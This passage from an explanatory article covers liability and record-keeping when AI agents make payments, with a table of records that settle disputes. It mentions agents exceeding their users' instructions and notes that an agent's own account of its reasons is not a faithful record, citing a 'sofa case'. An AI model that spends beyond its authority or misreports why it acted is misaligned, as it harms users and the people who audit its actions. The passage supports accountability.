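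Registration makes it easier to find the company behind a bad payment, but doesn't show whether the user wanted the payment. According to Mondaq, a provider that follows the rules will probably avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* argues that the networks' existing rules apply to agents. Networks, issuers and courts still have to work out how to apply them, and it is uncertain how long that will take and who will bear the losses until then.

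### Records that help in a dispute

Most of these disputes depend on what the principal allowed and when, so the useful records are those that establish these facts before a dispute arises.

| Disputed question | Useful record |
|---|---|
| What did the user allow? | The exact text and limits the user saw, with the time of approval |
| What did the agent do? | The tool call, the policy in force and the payment company's receipt |
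| Did a person approve it? | The approver's name and the evidence that person saw |
| Had the user withdrawn permission? | The time of the withdrawal and of the notice to the bank |
| What did the merchant promise? | The terms and return policy at the time of purchase |
| Did the shop owe the refund? | The delivery record, payment history and any inspection report |

A ticked box is weak evidence, according to Mondaq, because it doesn't establish what the user reviewed. For standing permissions, Help Net Security's interview recommends that the record show what the user originally granted and how the agent used that authority over time.

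The agent's own explanation deserves much less weight, as the sofa case showed. Thoughtworks warns that a model's account of its reasons isn't a faithful record of what caused its action.
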